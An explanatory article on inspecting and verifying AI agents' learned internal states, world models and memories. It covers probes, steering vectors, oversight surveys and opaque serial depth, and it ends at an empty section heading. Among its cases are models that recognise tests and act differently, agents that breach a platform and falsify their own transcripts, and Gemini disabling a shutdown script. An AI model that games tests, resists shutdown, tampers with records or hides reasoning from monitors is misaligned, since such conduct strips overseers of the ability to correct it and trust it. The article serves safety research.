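# Inspecting and verifying the learned internal states, world models and memories of AI agents

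## What an agent's learned internal state is, and what it means to inspect and verify it

An AI agent is a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools where needed to reach a goal. This is roughly the definition in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, and it covers a warehouse robot as well as a language model that edits files. Most such agents now run on neural networks, which learn the information they keep while working through training and experience, without an engineer writing it down. Inspecting an agent means finding out what that information is, and verifying an agent means checking a stated claim about that information by test or proof.

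A neural network does arithmetic in a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each unit in a layer computes one of these sums, so a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 4 puts out 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A layer's outputs, called its activations, are the next layer's input. The network computes new activations for every input, while its weights change only during training. Engineers choose the number of layers and the training task, but an automatic procedure sets the weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the network's error or raises its reward.

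### The agent as a loop

At each step an agent receives an observation x, holds an internal state z and takes an action a. Two expressions describe the whole cycle:

z′ = f(z, x)

a ~ p(a | z, x)

The update rule f combines the old state with the new observation to give the next state, z′. The second line gives each possible action a probability based on the state and the observation, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, use a fuller version of this loop, whose update also takes in the agent's own output and the environment's feedback. The shorter form includes both in the next observation.

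How much of an agent counts as z is a matter of convention. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of methods for training agents by reward, treats the parameters of the action rule as separate from z. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) counts everything about the agent as state, including its weights and update rules. The broader convention suits agents that keep learning after release, because a changed weight, like a stored note, can carry information from an old input to a later action.

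An agent needs a state because it rarely sees everything that matters. A record of every past observation would grow without limit, so *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) analyses agents that act on a running summary instead. The summary may be the last few camera frames, the current node of a small hand-built automaton, or a belief state, which gives a probability for each way the world might be. The agent loses nothing by using the summary if it is an information state, which roughly means that it predicts future reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. Each update uses only the old summary and the newest experience, so the agent cannot recover information it has discarded. Some ways of summarising a history therefore cannot be updated step by step, as *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* notes.

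In an invented example, a warehouse agent moves on a 12 by 12 grid and sees only the squares within two squares of its own. A door connects the loading bay to the shelves. At step 5 the agent passes the door, which is open. At step 40 it is at a junction, carrying a box, and must turn left for the door or right for a longer route. The door is now out of sight, so the agent's observation is the same whether the door was open or closed. If its turn depends on whether the door was open, that information came through z.

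### Where the state sits

In the simplest networks with memory, z is a single list of numbers, but in an agent built around a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, z can be stored in several places at once.

| Place | How information gets in | How it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Activations within one step | Each layer computes them from the layer before | Later layers take them as input; they are gone when the step ends |
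| Key-value cache | The network adds two vectors, a key and a value, for every token (word or piece of a word) at each attention layer | The network scores each new token against the stored keys and mixes in the values that match |
| Recurrent state | The network overwrites a vector of fixed size at every step | The same network takes the vector in at the next step |
| Vectors fed back as thoughts | The network produces an output vector and does not convert it into a word | The vector becomes the input to the next stretch of reasoning |
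| External notes | The model writes text to a file or scratchpad | Software puts the text back into the model's input |
| Vector store | Software converts a passage into a vector and saves both | Software fetches the passages whose vectors lie closest to the current query |
| Weights | A training procedure changes them | Every later computation multiplies by them |

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides agent memory into three forms: token-level memory, stored as separate units that a person or program can open and change; parametric memory, held in the weights; and latent memory, held in hidden vectors. Some are much easier to inspect than others. In *MAPLE* (2026), a proposed design for agent memory, a user can see, correct or delete a stored preference if it is text. A preference trained into the weights lacks that transparency, and latent memory usually disappears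 when the session ends. Papers differ somewhat in how they use these terms. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), for example, applies "parametric" to the parameters of a dedicated memory module.

Most deployed agents mix these forms. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe the usual language-model agent as a model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow. Its information about its task and surroundings is scattered across prompts, weights, vector stores, tools and controller code, and they conclude that this information is hard to inspect and update. For instance, the model often works out the goal again at each call, and no single record of the goal exists. The agent's notes file therefore contains only part of z.

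Within a network, where to look for the state depends on the architecture. A recurrent network passes all its information through one vector per step. In a transformer, an inspector needs the activations of all the tokens at a chosen layer, because information can bypass any smaller set. Each layer also adds its results to a shared running sum, the residual stream, so the same fact can be present at several layers, and editing it at one may have little effect.

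### Designed and learned state

Robots had internal states long before those states were learned. In a conventional design, the programmer sets up a map as a table of cells and decides, for example, that the cell at row 7, column 3 stands for the door and that the value 1 means open. Anyone with the documentation can read that cell and, if they have access, correct it.

A learned state may hold the same information without labels. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses while sensing only their own movement. The agents' memory was a recurrent state of 3,072 numbers, and neither their design nor their reward involved maps. They reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited. Without memory, their success rate fell to almost zero.

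The agents had no collision sensor, yet a simple classifier could detect from the 3,072 numbers in the state whether the last move had hit something, with 98% accuracy. Ten of the numbers were enough for 96%. A second network reconstructed the floor plan from the state. Its overlap with the true plan (the shared area divided by the combined area) averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% when the state came from an untrained agent. This is a partial map, and it relies partly on what the second network had learned about how houses are usually laid out. The strongest evidence came when the researchers gave an agent's final memory to a second agent, trained to work with such memories, and sent it over the same route. The second agent's paths were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest possible, about 13 percentage points better than with an empty memory, and it cut out detours that the first agent had made.

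When the team repeated the map-drawing test on agents with a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of a map. This result does not show whether the camera made a map unnecessary or the agents had a map in a form that the decoder could not recover.

Researchers often depict an agent's state as a set of separate parts. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), for example, lists memory, world model, goals and reward signals. Ordinary training does not make a network store these in separate numbers. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the raw state poorly suited to evaluation because it has too many dimensions, it cannot be compared between systems, and most of its dimensions match no feature of behaviour. They prefer to describe a system by its capabilities and tendencies. Their objection is fair against reading the state z number by number, but weaker against inspecting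 the internal state at all, because two agents can behave alike in every situation tested and still work differently.

### What a world model is

A program can predict a tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up every move sequence in a stored table, but it seems odd to say that it has a model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give this example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, as part of their search for a definition of "world model" that experiments could test. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) observe in *Beyond World Models* that the term has no agreed meaning. They use it in its most common sense, an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. People also call video generators such as Sora and Veo world models because their clips look physically plausible, but that doesn't establish what the networks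 represent internally.

Li and colleagues begin with a world W, for instance a real living room with a robot vacuum cleaner in it. A camera turns the state of the world, w, into an input α(w). They then cut the network in two. The first part, e, turns the input into activations, and the second part, d, turns the activations into an output. Next comes a simplified picture of the world, M, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, together with the rule φ that takes a person from the room to the plan. The activations contain the world model M if some simple function g recovers the picture from them:

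g(e(α(w))) = φ(w)

"Simple" often means linear, that is, a weighted sum of activations. Without a limit like this, the definition would be empty, because a complicated enough g could do all the computation itself.

Simplicity alone does not rule out trivial cases, so the paper adds two conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have read M straight from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear representation of geography, so a network that takes in those counts and contains the same representation may have learned nothing. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read M from the output. If engineers had trained the warehouse agent to announce whether the door was open, finding the door's state in its activations would be no surprise. A world model that meets both conditions, along with the limits on g and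 φ, is *nontrivial*.

The *causal* condition is that the second part of the network uses M to produce some aspect of the output, so that changing M inside the network changes that aspect predictably. One example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Holding that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made it write positive text. The neuron did not determine the next character, so its model was causal but not complete.

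Li and colleagues accept approximate equality, which is realistic but allows mixed cases. For example, researchers found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello represented the board internally, but later work found that it also relied on brittle rules of thumb. Li and colleagues also allow for *local* world models, which hold only in some situations, and suspect that general-purpose systems will have local models at best.

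Their definition covers the state of the world but not how actions change it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds this, requiring an internal model of hidden state, of how observations arise from it, and of how it changes when the agent acts. The wider definition is the useful one for an agent, because the warehouse agent needs to know both whether the door is open and that it can't get through a closed door by walking into it.

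### Four questions about an internal state

The claim that an agent "knows" a door is open can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. Philosophers who study neural networks have distinguished most of these meanings. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: they must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Verifying such a claim also raises the question of how to prove it.

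To test whether the agent's internal state z can be read, a researcher records z at step 40 of many runs and trains a probe, a small model that predicts from z whether the door was open. Mutual information measures how much the probe's answer reduces uncertainty about the door. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the formula as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose the door is open in half of all runs, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the probe is right 90% of the time when it predicts "open" and 90% of the time when it predicts "closed", about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and its answer carries about 0.53 bits of information about the door.

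**Does the agent use what the researcher read?** Yetman compares a representation to a street map of Toronto. If its owner can use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it still carries information about the streets, but it doesn't help anyone find their way. It also carries information about the ink at the printing works, which is irrelevant to any route. Likewise, the probe may have found a trace of the door that doesn't affect which way the agent turns. To find out, the researcher changes the trace from "open" to "closed" and checks whether the agent now turns right. The same doubt applies to plain text. Anyone can read a note that says "door open", but the model may still ignore it when choosing which way to turn.

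**Is it true of the world?** Suppose a worker shuts the door at step 20, but the agent's state z still holds "open". The probe reads the state correctly, and the agent acts on it and walks to a closed door. Inspecting z alone can't reveal the error, so somebody has to check the door. Harding includes the possibility of error because misrepresentation explains this kind of failure. The agent's world model may also be at fault, if it can't represent doors changing while the agent is elsewhere.

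**Can a claim about the agent be proved?** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, describes verification as assessing whether a system works as specified. This requires a specification, such as "if the door was closed when the agent last saw it, the agent never turns left at the junction." Tests can support that claim one run at a time, but a proof has to cover every history to which the claim applies. With only ten possible observations per step, there are up to 10⁴⁰ histories of 40 steps. The proof need not identify which numbers in z stand for the door. It also would not keep the agent away from the closed door in the run where the worker shut it at step 20, because the specification applies only when the agent last saw the door closed, and in that run the agent last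 saw it open.

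## Why inspection matters more as agents generalise and their architectures diverge

Developers already have ways to check an agent without looking inside it. They can test it, watch what it does and, with most language models, read the reasoning it writes. The argument for inspecting internal states as well has four steps:

1. A general agent meets more situations than anyone can test.
2. Two agents can behave alike in every test, differ inside, and behave differently later.
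3. Oversight now leans on features of present systems, above all reasoning and memories kept as readable text.
4. Some architectures drop those features, and the evidence they supplied would then have to come from the agent's internal state.

The first two steps are sound, and the third describes most agents in use. The last step is weaker because it depends on design choices developers can still change and leaves out the evidence in an agent's actions.

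### More situations than tests

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts matter to the warehouse agent, such as whether the door is open or a pallet blocks the aisle. They combine in 2²⁰ ways, about a million, and a simulator that runs one combination per second would take twelve days to run them all. With forty facts, it would take about 35,000 years.

Testers can sample, so a large number of possible situations does not by itself make testing inadequate. If an agent passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, its failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (At a failure rate of 3/n, n clean runs would occur about 5% of the time, since solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.) So 3,000 clean runs put the failure rate below about 0.1%, however many situations there are.

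The guarantee holds only if the agent's later work resembles a random draw from the same situations. The maker of a robot vacuum cleaner can roughly meet this condition, but the users of a general agent choose its tasks and think of new ones after release. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, describes current systems as browsing the internet, running code and working with other agents, sometimes in settings as sensitive as national infrastructure. Even a true failure rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures in a million runs.

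Inspectors also have more reason to expect a useful world model inside a more general agent. A theorem discussed later implies that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its surroundings.

### Identical test results, different goals

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, one that coincided with the intended goal during training. Suppose two versions of the warehouse agent, A and B, receive the positions of the shelves and the charging point at the start of each run. The positions vary between layouts, but the shelves and charging point are always side by side beyond the door. Training rewards an agent when the box arrives within one square of the shelves. Agent A has learned to head for the shelves, and agent B for the charging point. Both remember the door and deliver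 the box in all 1,000 tests (an invented figure), which puts each agent's failure rate below 0.3% in layouts of this kind. The manager then moves the charging point to the loading bay. Agent A still delivers to the shelves, but agent B takes every box to the charging point.

A tester who thought of moving the charging point would have discovered B's dependence on it in one run, without inspecting B's internal state. Inspection is most valuable for finding differences that nobody thought to test. But a probe would find the shelves' position in both agents, so it would not distinguish them. An intervention that changed the stored position of the charging point would redirect B and leave A on course, but the inspector would first have to suspect that the charging point mattered. Otherwise the inspector needs a method that can list what B's route depends on, and such methods are less mature than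 probes.

The agent may also behave differently in tests than in real work. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests may appear harmless during testing and act differently after release. Random sampling does not prevent this, because every sample is still a test.

Something similar happened when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. An Anthropic team then used a steering vector, a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept. The simplest way to make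 one is to record the activations h₁ for a prompt that suggests a test and h₂ for a similar prompt that does not, and take the difference v = h₁ − h₂. During the audit, the researchers subtract a multiple of v from the model's activations as it runs. With its test awareness partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

The 8% is not a clean measurement of what the model would do in real use. Nanda and colleagues note that it is hard to show that such a change comes from suppressed awareness rather than a side effect of the editing. Several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out the bad behaviour. Still, the audit team could show that the 0% was misleading without a full account of how the model worked.

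### What oversight relies on today

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which UK AISI published in May, is the most thorough survey of these dependencies. It draws on a literature review, original analysis and interviews with 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, NGOs and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. The table gives the main sources of evidence it discusses.

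| Source of evidence | What overseers get from it now | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Reasoning in text, which can expose attempts to game a test or a reward | The model does more of its reasoning without writing it |
| Actions | A record of what the agent did, useful when a harmful act is obvious | Agents take on work that people find harder to follow |
| Tests before release | Signs of unwanted abilities and tendencies | The model recognises the test and adjusts its behaviour |
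| Memories and messages | Text that a person can read | Agents store vectors, or change their weights between sessions |
| Activations | Probes, some of them already in production use | Training shifts how the model represents concepts |

The last row matters because tools for reading activations also depend on features of present models, including concepts that people can recognise. Activations are therefore not a dependable fallback when everything else fails.

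Taylor and colleagues rate each pathway for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem becomes as severe as stated before AI fully automates AI research. These ratings are expert judgement, but some evidence has since come from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the relevant properties in pre-release tests of new models. By December many were weakening, some faster than the team had expected in May.

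In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the May findings, UK AISI judges that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. Jordan Taylor's personal view is that overseers can usually catch a model that misbehaves deliberately, but do much worse when the model is unaware of its own flaw, as with some backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a particular behaviour).

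An incident in July 2026 shows both the strength and the weakness of written evidence. OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, had it been running. But the outside investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, had to work from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

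### If the text disappears

Suppose three builds of the warehouse agent all pass the open door at step 5. One writes "door open" in a notes file, another updates a recurrent vector, and the third makes a small change to its weights. All three turn left at step 40. Anyone can read the note, but an inspector has to train a probe to read the vector. The inspector has to examine the changed weights by comparing the network before and after the change and working out what the difference does. The probe trained for the vector doesn't help with this. Each new architecture may therefore need new tools and new evidence that they work.

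One technical reason to expect agents to rely somewhat less on text is that vectors can hold more information. A word picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536. An agent that passes vectors to itself avoids the limit on text, but whether it can use the extra capacity well is an empirical question. Text also has the advantage that developers can debug it.

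The experts in the May study disagreed about whether architectures with latent reasoning will become dominant. If they do, UK AISI points out, overseers will lose one of their strongest current sources of oversight, the agent's readable reasoning. That loss would matter less if overseers could prevent harm by monitoring actions and blocking, undoing or resampling suspicious outputs, but the experts also disagreed about whether this would be enough. Such controls can stop a plainly unauthorised money transfer, but they work less well when the individual actions look ordinary and only the plan behind them is harmful. In those cases, an overseer who can't read the agent's reasoning has little to go on except its internal state.

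Developers can also keep agents' reasoning and memory in text. Taylor and colleagues recommend this where possible, and they recommend leaving the most informative signals out of training so that these remain an independent check. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described readable reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile opportunity to monitor AI, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. After a summer of incidents with AI agents, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that developers must not give up people's ability to scrutinise AI in order to make it more capable.

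Even if every developer kept the written chain of thought, it could become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason for his team's change of direction at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of detail. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers can learn less from the chains of thought that both models still write.

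Lindsey's other reasons are more about explanation. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" or which part of the context led to the decision. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. These needs explain why the team wants better tools, but they are not evidence that the tools work. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, Anthropic does not yet consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be the main safeguard, though it already catches some problems that black-box monitoring misses.

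During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a tool that translates activations into English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). With it, they found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and they corroborated the tool's findings with independent methods.

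### The case against leaning on white-box methods

Google DeepMind's team gave up full reverse-engineering as its main goal a year before Anthropic's update. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They found that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, the conditions under which agents operate. Some of the obstacles come from the networks' structure. A network can represent more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent many concepts. When a researcher disables one component, others may compensate, making the disabled component look less important than it was.

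Much of the field's effort had gone into sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a short list of active features. The DeepMind team predicted that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, sparse autoencoders did not beat a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. The DeepMind team still values them for finding things nobody was looking for.

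*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) also quotes Neel Nanda, the first-named author of the DeepMind statement, as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." To illustrate, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden harmful goal, and that a tool flags 60 of these and 9 of the 900 harmless ones. A flagged model then has an 87% chance of being harmful (60 out of 69). For a model that passes, the chance falls from 10% to about 4% (40 out of 931). If the tool flags only 10 of the 100 harmful models, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Researchers can measure the detection rate on models in which they planted a goal, but they do not know how well that rate applies to goals that arose by accident.

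This objection is strong against treating a clean inspection as proof of safety, but much weaker against inspecting at all. Taylor and colleagues call white-box methods a promising backstop and recommend using them alongside tests, action monitoring and reading the agent's written reasoning, so that one method can cover gaps in another. This helps only to the extent that the methods fail for different reasons, so Taylor wants more research on which failures tend to occur together.

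A further objection is that simpler methods can sometimes answer the same question with less effort. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. White-box methods would have been resource-intensive on a model of that size, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. The model seemed confused by two instructions that it could not both follow. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they did not go on to white-box methods. They advise trying the simplest methods first and using complicated ones only if those fail. They no longer believe that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

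The advice is good, and the shutdown case is persuasive but limited. The approach worked there because the model's written reasoning was informative, and that is now at risk. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the behavioural tests had stopped working, and the team considers it very hard, at least in the long run, to build test data realistic enough to solve the problem without examining the model's internals. White-box tools take years to develop, so an overseer who invests only in easier black-box methods will have little to fall back on if those methods degrade.

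Diverging architectures would also matter less if different agents ended up with similar representations, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests they would. It holds that efficient concepts are largely a feature of the world, so different learning systems should arrive at much the same ones, and people should be able to recognise them. For example, a door is a useful concept for anything that has to get through a wall. The hypothesis remains unsettled, and the experts in the May study disagreed about how far AI systems will come to use non-human concepts. Even if it is true, it would only help inspectors work out which concepts to look for, not where each agent stores them. Two agents can share the concept of a door while one stores the door's state in a recurrent vector and the other in a key-value cache.

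### Would reading the world model be enough?

The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* relies on that hypothesis for a much bolder claim, that perfect access to an agent's world model would be enough for robust alignment, even if the agent's plans and values stayed opaque. The argument starts with the difficulty of specifying goals. A designer may want a box to be on a shelf, but can easily write only a reward based on sensor data, such as a camera image of the box on the shelf. The agent could earn that reward by taping a photograph over the lens. If the designer could find the agent's concept of the box being on the shelf, the reward could refer to that concept directly.

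The essay then suggests that developers could retrain the agent to aim at the right concept, or keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, which would remove any bad goals the old one had learned. It adds that with a better theory of agency, they might even write the search procedure by hand.

The essay also argues that the world model should be the easiest part of an agent to read, because planning and many learned habits all draw on it. Its contents therefore need a stable, shared format, and an inspector who worked out that format could decode the whole model at once. The inner workings of each habit don't need a shared format.

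The evidence from existing networks is not encouraging, as the essay acknowledges. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked about the tower, the model answered as if it were in Rome, but when asked about Rome, it did not mention the tower. If the model drew on a single shared store of facts, the edit should have changed both answers. The essay's explanation is that researchers have not yet found the unified world model, or that one appears only in more capable systems. Either could be right, but for now the claim depends on a structure that nobody has found.

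Reading an agent's world model is also not enough to know what the agent will do with it. Agents A and B in the warehouse can have identical, accurate models of where the shelves, the door and the charging point are, but nothing in those models shows which of these places B is heading for. The essay's proposal would replace B's goal without ever detecting it. That may be a reasonable way to build a new agent, but it is little help to someone who has to judge one already at work.

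## Measuring how much reasoning an architecture can do without writing it down

Before trying to read an agent's internal state, an inspector can work out how much reasoning the agent could do there without writing it down. An agent that can take only a few steps of reasoning between written words has to put any long plan into its text, where people can read it, but one that can take a million steps doesn't have to. The inspector can count the steps the architecture allows and test what the trained model solves when it must answer at once.

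### Counting the steps that must happen in order

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts a neural network's steps by treating the network as a circuit of gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that don't need each other's results can run at the same time, so depth counts only operations that have to follow one another.

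A circuit can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding them in pairs, adding the resulting sums in pairs, and then adding the last two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. The paper's small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one for multiplication and one for the rule that replaces negative values with zero. The second takes 4 steps, one for multiplication, two for addition and one for the zeroing rule. The output takes 3 steps, one for multiplication and two for addition, so the network's depth is 9.

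Many different circuits can compute the same function. The paper therefore defines the depth of a network with S parameters as that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

C ranges over circuits that compute the network's function f with at most polynomially many gates in S. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could make a very deep network look shallow.

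The inspector then marks some points in the computation as interpretable: the inputs, the outputs and usually every token the model writes. For each marked point u, let f_u be the function that computes u from the marked points before it. The definition is then:

opaque serial depth = max over u of Depth(f_u)

Researchers measure how much reasoning an architecture can do without writing it down by the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable point. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so they count the steps in the circuit that the network already implements, which gives an upper bound.

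Counting layers would be easier than measuring circuit depth, but designers disagree about what a layer is. Circuit depth also has a basis in theory. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time, including planning when actions have uncertain results. These theorems describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so an inspector can't use them to work out which plan is too long for a particular network.

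### Why text is a bottleneck for a transformer

A transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Information can move up to the next layer, and attention can carry it right to later tokens, but it can't move down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes a token and takes it in as input. Korbak and colleagues based their case for monitoring the chain of thought partly on this fact, and opaque serial depth makes it precise.

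Other designs let information take longer paths. The table gives the growth rates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive, without constant factors. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, K the number of reasoning steps and D the number of values in an activation vector.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows as | Longest unreadable path |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | L × (log T + log D) | Once up through the layers |
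| Network with recurrent blocks | (L + T) × log D | Up through the layers and right, one token at a time |
| Transformer that feeds vectors back as thoughts | L × K × (log T + log D) | Up through all the layers again for every thought |
| Model with unreadable persistent memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Through any number of earlier sessions |
| Text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage and revises it in rounds | Depth of one round | Once through the network, since every round produces text |

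Recurrence lifts the limit because the path grows with the length of the input as well as the number of layers. Feeding vectors back has a larger effect, since each vector re-enters at the first layer and can use every layer again. An agent with persistent memory can fetch a stored vector, work on it and store the result for later, so the chain can continue across sessions.

The text diffusion row shows a weakness of opaque serial depth as a measure. If one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7", a person can read both without learning why the answer changed. A chain of thought often gives the reason, but a model that writes one can have the same opaque serial depth as a text diffusion model.

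### Figures for existing models

For Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these upper bounds by hand:

| Model | Formula | Depth at maximum input length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

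Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's 4,490. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. The team wrote a program that takes seconds to calculate the bound from a model's code. It overestimates by about 28%, partly because it separately counts some additions that a tighter circuit would merge.

The same program gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. This one had 91 billion parameters, with 11 billion active at a time. The paper concludes that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. That is plausible, since experts run in parallel and add parameters without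 adding steps. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and the program assumed a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and the program assumed its maximum length of about 128,000 tokens. If depth is proportional to the number of layers, the difference in layers alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gap.

### Redwood's practical version

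All these figures depend on which points count as interpretable, and the original paper leaves that to judgement. One test it suggests is to replace the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase. If performance falls, the model may have been using something in the text besides its ordinary meaning, though unfamiliar wording can also cause a drop.

Redwood Research instead proposes a fixed rule for deciding whether a model's written tokens count as readable. They count if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material people can understand, if it has not gained new kinds of output such as vectors or invented symbols, and if developers have not turned the tokens into a code for some other kind of data. Redwood calls the resulting measure NLS depth. The rule is permissive, because text still counts after heavy reinforcement learning even if the reasoning has become gibberish.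 But a developer can calculate NLS depth before training starts, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. Redwood wants companies to disclose it.

For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula, with both logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

Redwood lets a single gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so its figures are lower than Google DeepMind's and not comparable with them. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives roughly 2,000.

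Suppose the warehouse agent runs on a transformer that has 4 layers, uses vectors of 256 numbers and handles texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Since log₂ 256 = 8 and log₂ 1,024 = 10, each layer has a depth of 4 × 8 + 10 + 17 = 59.

| Design | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, writing every token | 4 × 59 | 236 |
| The same four layers, looped 10 times per token | 10 × 236 | 2,360 |
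| The same four layers, feeding vectors back over 100 tokens | 100 × 236 | 23,600 |

All three designs can have the same number of weights. The agent that writes 100 tokens of reasoning also does about 23,600 sequential steps, but an overseer can read a new token after every 236. Notes, summaries and messages to other agents don't add to the number of steps between readable outputs if they are text. If they are vectors, the steps along the longest chain of them count toward that number.

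Redwood says that no open-source model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown so slowly that doubling it by looping a model's layers would match the increase from years of ordinary scaling. Looping need not increase depth, though, since a model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an unlooped model with 120 layers.

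The measure can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of operations with many sequential steps but very little computation, which Redwood considers a flaw in the measure's definition. Kimi-K3 also has unusual depth for its number of layers, but Redwood finds this somewhat concerning because it comes from a change in how the model handles earlier tokens.

### How a shared cache breaks the limit

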